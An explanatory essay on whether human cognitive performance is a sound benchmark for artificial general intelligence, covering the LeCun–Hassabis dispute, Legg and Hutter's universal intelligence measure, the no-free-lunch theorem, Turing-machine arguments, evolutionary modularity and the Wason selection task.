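# Whether human cognitive performance can serve as a benchmark for general intelligence

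## What it means to use people as the benchmark

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed kind of machine that could handle many kinds of problems, as people do, instead of just one. By most definitions, a machine is general once it can match people. Whether this is a good standard depends partly on whether people are general themselves, and two of the best-known researchers in the field publicly disagreed about this in December 2025.

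Yann LeCun, then Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, said in a podcast episode of 15 December 2025 (The Information Bottleneck, *EP20*) that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people are good at the problems they can think of and mistake this for being good at every sort of problem; their generality is "simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, which quotes both men, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but held that brains are still "extremely general" in what they could in principle learn.

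LeCun had made this argument before, in a talk in Paris that Language Log transcribes in *AMI not AGI?*. He called AGI "kind of a misnomer", because human intelligence is "quite specialized", and said that Meta preferred the name Advanced Machine Intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, makes the argument at length. It rejects the charge of confusion and says that people have neither universal intelligence nor the general kind that Hassabis credits them with. *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (Sullivan, 2025) reports that many people in AI and neuroscience reply that humans can be generalists without being the best at everything, including arithmetic, where calculators outperform them.

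Both sides agree that people can do many things and cannot do many others. Much of their disagreement is about which of these facts the word "general" should reflect.

### Basic terms

Researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence. *The limits of machine intelligence* (Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, 2019) observes that people ordinarily associate intelligence with solving hard problems, reasoning reliably and processing information quickly. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which makes breadth part of the definition. For most of the argument about human benchmarks, it is enough to define intelligence as the ability to solve problems.

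A task is one job with a test of success, such as multiplying two four-digit numbers or winning a game of chess. A domain is a family of tasks that draw on the same knowledge and skills, such as arithmetic, chess or cookery. The borders between domains are partly conventional. Arithmetic and algebra can count as one domain or two, so a claim that a system covers "many" domains depends on how the domains are divided.

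A narrow system works in one domain or a few. A pocket calculator is narrow, and so was Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A ten-year-old would lose to both machines at their own tasks, but can follow a story, learn the rules of a new card game and find the way home from school. Shevlin and colleagues describe the difference as people's ability to apply the same core set of mental resources to a wide range of tasks. From here on, general intelligence means the ability to solve, or learn to solve, problems across many different domains. The dispute is about how many domains are required, and which ones.

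Breadth is separate from skill. A calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) could attempt many tasks but were not very good at them. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) treats skill level and generality as independent dimensions for this reason.

"Human-level" means equal to the performance of a stated group of people on a stated set of tasks. Unless both are stated, the phrase has no fixed meaning. A chess program that beats every child in a school but loses to every grandmaster is above human level if the comparison group is the children and below it if the group is the grandmasters.

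A benchmark, in the technical sense, is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. People are a benchmark for machines in the looser sense of a standard of comparison. The two senses are linked by the human baseline, which is the measured scores of a sample of people on the same tasks that the machine attempts. Suppose two hundred adults work through fifty long multiplications with pencil and paper. Their scores are the baseline, and a calculator will beat nearly all of them. If the adults may use calculators too, the machine's lead disappears. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, therefore ask that people and machines work under the same conditions, including the same instructions, answer format and tools. They also propose using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which would set a higher bar than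 a sample of schoolchildren.

### How the human comparison entered definitions of AGI

The comparison with people is older than the term AGI. When John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, they meant a machine behaving "in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Shevlin and colleagues point out that this description covers narrow systems, such as chess programs, as well as general ones.

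Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about how new technologies might set off arms races. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in almost any operation "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". The examples included running a factory, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. Such a system had to be able to take a person's place, which was what mattered to a military planner, but it did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

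The term then went unnoticed until others invented it again. Around 2001, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalled in an interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), that he found the title too provocative, since narrow AI is also real, and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked "pizazz" but used it anyway. The name stuck, and a workshop in Bethesda followed in 2006 and a yearly conference series from 2008.

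The definition in that book, which Burnell and colleagues quote, does not mention people. It requires "the ability to solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts", the capacity to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was made, and some self-understanding and self-control. The editors certainly had human ability in mind, but their wording does not make it the standard. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel concedes that every real system is better at some kinds of problem than at others, so none is totally general, which is much of what LeCun would say later, and concludes that generality comes in degrees.

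Most later definitions again refer to human abilities. Shevlin and colleagues define AGI as AI that can solve almost all the tasks that humans can solve. Hassabis has spoken of a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", and OpenAI's charter of systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goldfeder and colleagues sort such definitions by whether the machine must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. A machine could meet one of these definitions and fail another, which helps explain how announcements of AGI can be years apart. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that language models had already reached AGI, arguing that the models could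 do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser writes that in September 2026 OpenAI said AGI might have arrived, or be imminent, with its new model Astra. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, a machine well beyond any human being.

### Four uses of the human case

People can serve as an example of general intelligence, its definition, a scale for measuring it, or a threshold for it. Writers often shift between these uses, although each assumes something different about people.

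People show by example that some degree of generality is possible. They are physical systems of modest size that can learn to read, cook and do algebra, so no law of nature forbids a physical system from having that range of abilities. Shevlin and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that nothing in principle puts general intelligence beyond machines, and they also cite the memory and tool use of crows and their relatives. The argument requires only that people be general to some extent. It leaves open whether other minds could be far more general, and whether a machine would have to resemble a person to have general intelligence.

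Defining general intelligence as what people have is a much stronger claim. Goldfeder and colleagues object that this is circular because researchers define generality in human terms and then hold up humanity as the model of it. The objection is sound against anyone who does both. Under such a definition, "people are general" is true by stipulation, like "the standard metre is a metre long", so it can't be evidence of anything. But one can define generality without mentioning people, as Goertzel and Pennachin's book does, and then check whether people meet the definition. One can also say openly that "AGI" is just a label for a machine that matches people, and claim nothing further about generality.

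Using people as a measuring scale assumes less about them than either of these. Burnell and colleagues would score a machine on each mental ability by the percentage of the human sample it outperforms. Engineers rate engines in horsepower without supposing that a horse is the ideal engine, and a score against human beings can likewise be informative even if human abilities are an odd assortment. However, the scale can't distinguish between machines that outperform everyone, so two chess programs that both beat every living player get the same mark even if one always beats the other.

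A threshold is a point on such a scale at which something is supposed to change. Burnell and colleagues say that a machine with all the cognitive capabilities of human beings would mark "a historic moment and a philosophical milestone". Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", since there is no reason to think intelligence peaks with people. Both can be right, because a point can be arbitrary for one purpose and important for another. Chace reports in *Never work with children or animals … or humans* that Goertzel also considers the human level an important yardstick for economists and sociologists, though less so for mathematicians. An employer choosing between a machine and an applicant has good reason to care whether the machine would do the job as well. Gubrud's 1997 definition relied on this kind of practical threshold.

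LeCun accepts one use of the human benchmark and rejects another. He denies that people are an example of general intelligence and objects to defining it by them, but he still compares machines with people. Fortune (2026) reported that he and Hassabis, in separate remarks at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a month after their exchange, both said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the goal that Goldfeder and colleagues would put in place of AGI, also uses a human threshold, since it includes learning to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do. These positions are consistent because one can ask whether a machine has passed people at a set of tasks without thinking that the set is general.

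LeCun's rejection of the example is also less complete than it sounds. Goldfeder and colleagues describe people as "capable of accomplishing or quickly learning a wide range of incredible things", which amounts to saying that people have some general intelligence, on the modest definition given above.

### What "general" can mean

Psychologists who study mental tests use "general intelligence" to describe a pattern in scores. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, known as *g*, summarises this tendency. Goertzel counts the resemblance to *g* among the attractions of the name AGI. But a common factor describes how individuals differ from one another, and it can exist even when all of them have narrow abilities. If some calculators have weaker batteries than others, the ones that add quickly will also divide quickly. Their scores would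 yield a common factor even though all of them can only do arithmetic.

Generality can also mean speed of learning. The AI researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains relative to the experience and built-in knowledge it uses. By this measure, a child who grasps a card game after two rounds shows more intelligence than a program that plays it better after a million rounds. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet.

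Breadth of learning is separate from speed, because a slow learner may still be able to learn almost anything. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two claims about breadth that they think people confuse. The first is that an average educated adult can already do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. The second is that human intelligence can specialise in any given field, so one person becomes a surgeon and another a plumber. The second claim doesn't require any single person to master every field.

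In the most demanding sense, a general intelligence succeeds on every problem. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure uses this sense, scoring an agent over all the environments that a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. When LeCun says that human generality is an illusion, he is comparing people against all possible problems, most of which nobody has thought of. Hassabis's reply is about what a brain could learn with enough time, memory and data.

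## Intelligence across every possible problem

To test whether human intelligence is general without assuming that it is, one could define intelligence over all possible problems and then see how people score. Legg and Hutter (2007) attempted such a definition in *Universal Intelligence*. They distilled earlier definitions, many by psychologists, into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

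### The universal intelligence measure

In Legg and Hutter's scheme, an agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, whether a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment is whatever responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The best policy is always to guess one if the coins are fair, but the agent isn't told whether they are. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

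The agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every environment, multiplied by a weight for that environment and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its score.
- μ is a single environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
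- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of program.

If one environment has a 10-bit program and another a 20-bit program (real ones would be far longer), their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576. An agent then adds about a hundred times as much to its score by collecting a tenth of the possible reward in the simpler environment as by collecting all the possible reward in the more complex one.

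Deep Blue therefore gets a very low score. Chess is complex enough to have a small weight, and Deep Blue scores little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which action has brought the best rewards after each observation, takes that action nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. The crude program would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest score. It considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

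Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank on this scale. They expected a person to find the pattern in a very simple environment, but pointed out that much of the human brain is specialised for processing signals from human sense organs. They wondered whether people might score no higher than some learning programs.

The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Legg and Hutter could not give all environments equal weight, because there are infinitely many and an equal share for each would be zero. They gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. On intelligence tests, 10 is the correct answer, and Legg and Hutter take this as a sign that using Occam's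 razor is part of what people mean by intelligence.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force. Agents that prefer simple explanations score well on this measure partly because it favours simple environments, so their high scores aren't independent evidence that the preference is intelligent.

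### Computing the score

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because finding K for an environment means ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will eventually stop. A short program that works puts an upper limit on K, but usually leaves open whether a shorter one exists. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that longer calculations can approach the true value but may never reach it.

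Legg and Hutter replied that a definition need not be a practical test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although they can check for only some. A practical version of the intelligence measure could run the agent in a large sample of simulated environments and replace K with a quantity that is computable because it also counts a program's running time.

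The C-Test, an earlier test by the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo, does something similar with letter sequences. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g, because two simpler sequences alternate, and has a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter report that the C-Test gave reasonable results with people. But it only tests prediction, whereas their own measure also requires the agent to act.

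### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on its language, so Legg and Hutter also had to choose a reference machine, which is in effect a programming language. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. Because K is an exponent, a change of ten bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

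Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of reference machine can have an enormous effect on an agent's score. Suppose a version of AIXI built on one machine starts by going left. Another reference machine gives 99.9 per cent of the total weight to an environment where going left first brings no reward ever again and any other first action brings the maximum reward for ever. On that machine's scale, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. A reference machine could be chosen in the same way to give a low score to a person whose first action is predictable.

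Conversely, Leike and Hutter show that for any program, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close as one likes to the top of the scale. A badly chosen machine can also make AIXI behave badly. Suppose AIXI starts out nearly certain that leaving a fixed routine means the lowest possible reward forever. It will then stick to the routine as long as the routine yields even a little reward, so it never learns that the belief is wrong.

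Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, but it is hard to say which machines are natural. They describe one attempt to find a neutral choice, which failed because it needed a mathematical object that does not exist. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translation to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

Legg and Hutter's measure thus avoids using people as the standard but still depends on a judgement about which problems count most. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes a similar point in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. The agent that scores highest on the measure performs best on average under one particular probability distribution. Easwaran doubts that anything could be a universal intelligence in this sense unless some distribution is objectively correct.

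### The no-free-lunch theorem

Critics of general intelligence often appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns methods of searching through a finite set of options without checking the same one twice. All such methods do equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem on that set. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) describes a parallel result for learning, that all learning algorithms have the same expected error when averaged uniformly over all the functions they might have to learn.

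A small example shows how this works. Three boxes, A, B and C, each contain either a 0 or a 1, and the task is to find a 1 in as few openings as possible. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. One of them contains no 1 at all, so every order of opening fails equally. The other seven compare as follows:

| Contents of A, B, C | Openings needed, starting from A | Openings needed, starting from C |
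|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 11/7 | 11/7 |

Both orders take 11 openings in total, an average of about 1.57, and so does any other order. Changing the order partway through doesn't help either. If A holds a 0, three fillings remain possible. B holds a 1 in two of them, and so does C, so neither is a better choice to open next.

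If A always contains a 1, only four fillings remain: 1, 0, 0; 1, 1, 0; 1, 0, 1; and 1, 1, 1. Starting from A takes one opening every time. Starting from C takes 3, 2, 1 and 1 openings, an average of 1.75. One method is now better than the other because of a regularity in the problems. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to the full set with equal weights.

In a 2017 essay, Chollet used the theorem to argue that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", because no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues use it to argue that building an AI that can do anything computable is not a feasible goal. They also argue that a system that spreads a finite supply of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

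In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that not all possible problems occur equally often in the real world. If every sequence of coin flips were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would give an observer no information about the next flip, but in the real world such a run is excellent evidence that the coin is biased. A learner must expect some regularity to benefit from experience at all, and the actual universe is regular enough for that expectation to help.

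Yudkowsky compared several ways of predicting coin flips. One predictor always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. A second uses Laplace's rule of succession, which sets the probability of heads at (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). After four heads and no tails, it gives heads a 5/6 chance. Within a couple of hundred flips, it does about as well as the first predictor on the 73 per cent coin, and it can adapt to any other bias. But on the repeating sequence heads, tails, tails, it only learns that a third of the flips are heads, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts each flip almost perfectly. An ideal predictor that could find any pattern generated by a short enough program would be more general still, although no ordinary computer could run it. Yudkowsky concluded that some methods are more general than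 others in the kind of world we live in, even if none is more general across all conceivable worlds.

Laplace's rule is also a problem for the argument from energy. One short formula handles every possible bias, so a learner doesn't have to divide its resources among infinitely many coins. The argument works only if different tasks have little in common.

Legg and Hutter had already replied to the no-free-lunch objection by pointing out that the theorem requires equal weights, which their measure doesn't use. They knew that sensible learning can fail. In one of their examples, a stranger repeatedly offers a player a ten-dollar note. Saying "yes" wins the money the first twelve times but gets the player shot the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Learning from experience is still intelligent, because in most worlds with a simple pattern,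 players do better by finding it.

A forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, calls the theorem uninteresting for a different reason, which is that a useful intelligence only has to do well in most environments. This holds only if "most" means most of the environments that an agent is likely to meet, or that somebody cares about. If all environments count equally, most have no usable pattern, and no method does well in them.

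The theorem does support a more modest claim, which Hassabis conceded in his reply to LeCun. Majumdar argues that generality is always relative to a range of tasks, their relative frequency and the resources available, and proves that an agent can count as general under one distribution of tasks and fail under another. But the proof uses one distribution with all its weight on a single task the agent does well, and another with all its weight on a single task it does badly. It leaves open whether people would count as general under some reasonable distributions but not others.

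### The Turing-machine argument

Hassabis argues, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, that human brains are extremely general because they are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed list of rules, and a universal Turing machine can run any program that any computer can run. Hassabis says a system with such an architecture is in theory "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He also describes AI foundation models, the large models that underlie most current AI systems, as extremely general.

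The premise about brains is reasonable if people may use tools. Someone with a pencil and paper can carry out any program by hand, one step at a time, though they may run out of paper or die before it finishes. Goldfeder and colleagues call the premise "far from an obvious fact" but grant it for the sake of argument.

The premise about learning needs more support. A universal machine is guaranteed to be able to run a program it is given, but not to work out the right program from examples. Unlimited time narrows this gap, since a learner that could recognise success could try solutions until one worked. But success is weaker evidence of intelligence when the learner has more time because, as Legg and Hutter note, solving a problem this way might not require much intelligence.

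Another objection applies even if both premises are true. Any programmable computer is universal in the same sense, apart from its limited memory. An old laptop with no software could run a human-level AI if someone supplied the program, enough memory and enough time. So if universality is enough to make a brain general, the empty laptop is general too. Hassabis could answer that he means systems that learn for themselves, and the laptop doesn't. But then the generality comes from the learning method, not the universal hardware, and its extent depends on what the method can learn in practice.

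Easwaran suspects that much talk of general intelligence confuses whatever people have with Turing's idea of universal computation. Intelligent behaviour has to suit the circumstances, so it usually has to be fast enough. A universal machine generally runs much more slowly than the machine it imitates, and the imitated machine's intelligence may lie mostly in the code that the universal machine has to be given.

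Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people, with finite memory, time and attention, "handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems". The arithmetic supports this. A rule that takes the answers to thirty yes-or-no questions and returns a yes or a no must cover just over a billion combinations of answers, so the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of that number. Nearly all of these rules are patternless, so the only way to learn one is to memorise about a billion separate answers, which nobody could do in a lifetime.

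However, nobody expects a general intelligence to solve these problems. A machine with a large memory could store one such rule, but neither people nor machines could work out the missing answers from a sample, because the answers follow no pattern. The count shows that people, like every finite system, fall far short of universality, but it doesn't show how well they do on problems that have some structure. Chess is more informative, because it has plenty of structure and people still play it much worse than computers do. LeCun attributes this to people's lack of memory for searching through possible moves. Hassabis grants that even the champion Magnus Carlsen has limited memory and time, but is more impressed that people invented chess.

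### From imperfect to no generality

People do not have universal intelligence, and no physical machine could have it in full either. LeCun's claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence follows from this only if anything less than perfect generality is not generality. By 2019, Chollet had described human intelligence as general only "in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues come close to saying that generality must be perfect when they call this description a contradiction in terms.

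Yudkowsky argues that no mind can be perfectly general, since a trivial program can beat even the greatest possible mind at one problem. His example uses a one-way hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled code of fixed length. Computing the code is easy, but if the function is secure, there is no practical way to recover the text from the code. Suppose someone chooses a long random string, computes its code and writes a tiny program that only prints the string. The program correctly answers the question "Which string has this code?" A superintelligence of any size could not, unless it looked inside the program or tricked someone into revealing the string.

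Yudkowsky thinks it would be a fallacy to conclude from this that people's ability to learn far more domains than chimpanzees can is nothing special. He is right, because an advantage can be real even if it is a matter of degree and falls short of an ideal. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* makes a similar point about strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than the writer's grandmother because he would beat her at lifting all sorts of weights, and saying so doesn't require a perfect essence of strength. Likewise, an intelligence can be general in a limited sense without contradiction, just as a person can be strong for a human being.

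Comparing generality is still harder than comparing buckets. If one mind could solve everything another could, and more, it would clearly be more general. The hash example shows that this rarely happens, since even a tiny program can do something that a far more capable mind can't. Most comparisons therefore require some judgement about how much each problem counts. Leike and Hutter's results show that strange enough weights can reverse almost any ranking, but some rankings are hard to reverse without them. For example, a ten-year-old ranks as more general than a calculator unless nearly all the weight goes to arithmetic.

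Yudkowsky says the same of people and octopuses. Chollet had written that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human. Yudkowsky replies that the human specialism is much broader, because people have walked on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived. They could do so because the Moon is enough like the Earth for past experience to remain a guide. Human intelligence would be useless in a universe where the future had nothing to do with the past.

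Easwaran agrees that people are clearly more general than thermostats and calculators, and probably more so than most bacteria and plants and many animals. But he thinks some other animals, along with corporations, governments, Wikipedia and some AI systems, are too different from people for either side to count as more general. A person and a language model could be such a pair, since which one came out as more general would depend on whether the list had more tasks like tying shoelaces or more like translating between forty languages.

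## The view that human abilities are specialised by evolution

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from biology that human intelligence isn't general. They write that evolution specialised people in the skills needed to survive in the physical world, and that people adapt well only to tasks of that sort. Evolutionary psychologists have argued for specialisation in much more detail since the 1980s, but they were mainly interested in the mind's internal workings and drew a different conclusion about how much people can do.

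### The argument from natural selection

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, argued in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that evolution would have produced a mind full of domain-specific mechanisms, each built for one kind of problem. They list mechanisms for recognising faces, learning grammar, using tools, looking after children and making friends, among others. Supporters and critics call this thesis massive modularity. Tooby and Cosmides were arguing against the blank-slate view, in which babies start with a few all-purpose abilities, such as learning, imitation and reasoning, and get everything else from experience.

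Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, start from the premise that a new trait spreads by natural selection if it helps its bearers, or their relatives, to leave more descendants. Selection takes many generations to build a complex mechanism, so the problem the mechanism solves has to keep recurring. They conclude that the mind should be well designed for the problems of Pleistocene hunter-gatherers, who lived before farming began, but not necessarily for any wider class of problems. Chess and college statistics are not among the problems it evolved to solve, because skill at them would not have helped a hunter-gatherer survive or have children.

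The second premise is that success means different things in different domains. Ripeness is a useful sign for choosing fruit but not for choosing a husband. Someone who has learned to avoid sex with relatives would be wrong to avoid helping them too. Because no single observable sign marks success in every domain, Cosmides and Tooby argue that a learner needs a separate built-in standard for each, and at least as many mechanisms as standards. They compare the mind to the body, which has a heart to pump blood and a liver to remove poisons because no single organ could do both well.

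Some of these standards would be very hard to learn from experience. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours helping a relative when

c < r × b

- c is the cost to the helper, measured in lost reproduction.
- b is the benefit to the relative, measured in the same way.
- r is how closely the two are related, which is ½ for full siblings.

Suppose that by helping her brother, a woman would lose 3 units of fitness and he would gain 4. Selection favours her refusing, because her loss is more than half his gain. But their mother is equally related to both, so selection favours her urging the daughter to help whenever the brother would gain more than the daughter would lose, as he would here. Selection favours the brother's asking for help even more strongly. The people who might teach the woman how much to help therefore have reasons to teach her a different rule from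 the one selection favours for her. She can't learn the right rule from its results either, because they take generations to appear. Cosmides and Tooby infer that selection must have built the rule in.

The third premise is that an unguided learner faces too many possibilities, a problem known as combinatorial explosion. If a person can do any of 100 things each minute, there are 10,000 possible sequences after two minutes, a trillion after six and 10^120 after an hour. Most would be useless or fatal, and nobody has time to compare them. Learning raises the same difficulty, since infinitely many grammars fit any finite set of sentences a child has heard. Tooby and Cosmides argue that built-in knowledge of particular domains has to rule out most of the possibilities in advance.

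In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby (2002) support this view with experiments on infants and on perception. They report that babies less than ten minutes old turn towards face-like patterns but not towards scrambled versions of them. By about ten weeks, babies look surprised when one solid object seems to pass through another. Human colour vision also has built-in assumptions. It corrects for changes in daylight, so a banana looks yellow both at noon and at sunset. But it can't correct for the light of the sodium lamps in some car parks, which human ancestors never encountered, so red, green and blue cars all look brown there.

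### How much the premises support

The first premise explains why a mechanism exists, but not everything it can do. Cosmides and Tooby make this point themselves with a toaster. Knowing that it is for toasting bread helps to explain its parts, but it is also heavy enough to hold down paper. They accept that people can solve problems their ancestors did not face, but add that people generally do poorly and unevenly at tasks such as chess and statistics. However, whether people are bad at chess depends on the comparison, since they play much worse than computers but far better than any other animal.

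Changing circumstances may themselves also have been a recurring problem. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of !Kung San hunters in southern Africa, who tip their arrows with poison from the larvae of a local beetle. Evolution can't have built a mechanism for this trick, since most humans have never encountered the beetle. In their 2002 chapter, they call the ability to exploit such local facts improvisational intelligence, and contrast it with dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems. The fictional swordsman Zorro improvises when he plays the fool, which has no value in itself but hides his identity. Because improvisers need to pursue so many odd intermediate goals, Cosmides and Tooby expect them to be able to pursue many goals unconnected with survival too. Selection for a few biological results can therefore produce a mind with much wider uses.

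The second premise supports separate standards better than it supports separate ways of reasoning. A satellite navigation system uses the same method to find a route to a restaurant or a hospital, although a good restaurant and a good hospital have little in common. A person may likewise need different mechanisms to value food and friendship, but use the same memory and planning to obtain both. Hamilton's rule is also an unusual case, because the relevant result is the number of descendants generations later, whereas an engineer can learn much sooner whether a bridge stands up.

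Combinatorial explosion is a serious problem for a learner with no guidance, but guidance does not have to be specific to one domain. In the example of 100 possible actions each minute, there are a trillion six-minute plans to compare if every choice affects every other. If each minute can be judged separately, there are only 600 options. Dividing a problem into nearly independent parts works in cookery as well as in engineering. Tooby and Cosmides agree that some general techniques are useful, and say that selection could add them to a mind that already had specialised mechanisms. Their argument favours a mind with both general and specialised mechanisms over one with only general mechanisms.

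They also thought that any successful learning system must logically have specialised content, and supported this with research on early neural networks. Language models have since learned grammar from text without a built-in grammar of any human language. The psychologist Steven Pinker points out that one of them, GPT-3, trained on half a trillion words, equivalent to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children become fairly good speakers in three years. Built-in knowledge might therefore explain why children learn language so quickly, even though a system can learn it without that knowledge.

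### Fodor's more limited modularity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor had proposed a different division of the mind in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). On Fodor's view, input systems such as vision are modular, which means among other things that they work quickly and automatically and make little use of a person's other knowledge. In a visual illusion, for example, someone who has measured two lines and knows they are equally long may still see one as longer.

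Fodor thought that central reasoning worked differently. To decide whether a neighbour is away, a person might consider the post on the doormat, a remark from last week and the date of the school holidays. Almost any fact could matter, so a mechanism restricted to one kind of information would be badly suited to the task. Evolutionary psychologists disagreed. Barrett and Kurzban (2006) explain in *Modularity in Cognition* that massive modularity extends the idea of specialised mechanisms to reasoning, judgement and decision-making, and that it has provoked an enormous controversy.

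Part of the disagreement is about the word "module". Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *Functional Specialization and the Adaptationist Program*, trace the term to AI, where it meant a mechanism or program organised to perform a particular function. A module in this sense can be specialised and still exchange information freely with other modules. Cosmides and Tooby think that people combine information across domains far more than other animals do. For example, hunters can use what they know about bison anatomy when they make weapons. Their position is therefore less opposed to Fodor's than the two uses of the word suggest. Neither position implies that human reasoning can deal with only a few subjects.

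### The Wason selection task

The best-known experiments on specialised reasoning use a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. *The logic of social exchange* (Cosmides, 1989) includes a version in which the participant checks records at a school, where anyone with a D rating must have documents marked with code 3. Each of four cards has a student's rating on one side and the document code on the other. The visible sides are D, F, 3 and 7, and the participant has to choose the cards that could reveal a mistake.

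The correct cards are D and 7, because the D card may have the wrong code on the back and the 7 card may have a D on the back. The 3 card can't break the rule whatever is on its other side, and the rule doesn't apply to the F card. Most people choose D alone or D and 3. When the rule only links letters and numbers, fewer than one person in ten usually gives the right answer.

People do much better on another problem with the same logical form. Participants imagine that they work in a Boston bar and have to make sure that everyone drinking beer is over 20. The cards show a beer drinker, a Coke drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. Most people correctly check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink.

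Cosmides explains the difference by social exchange, in which one person has to give something up or meet some other requirement to receive a benefit. People who exchanged favours but could not notice cheats would often have lost out, so selection should have produced a mechanism for detecting anyone who took a benefit without meeting the requirement. Cosmides reviewed earlier experiments and found that in all 16 that used ordinary social contracts of this kind, people did substantially better than with abstract rules. In the 19 that used other everyday rules, about subjects such as food and transport, people did substantially better in 3, slightly better in 2 and no better in 14.

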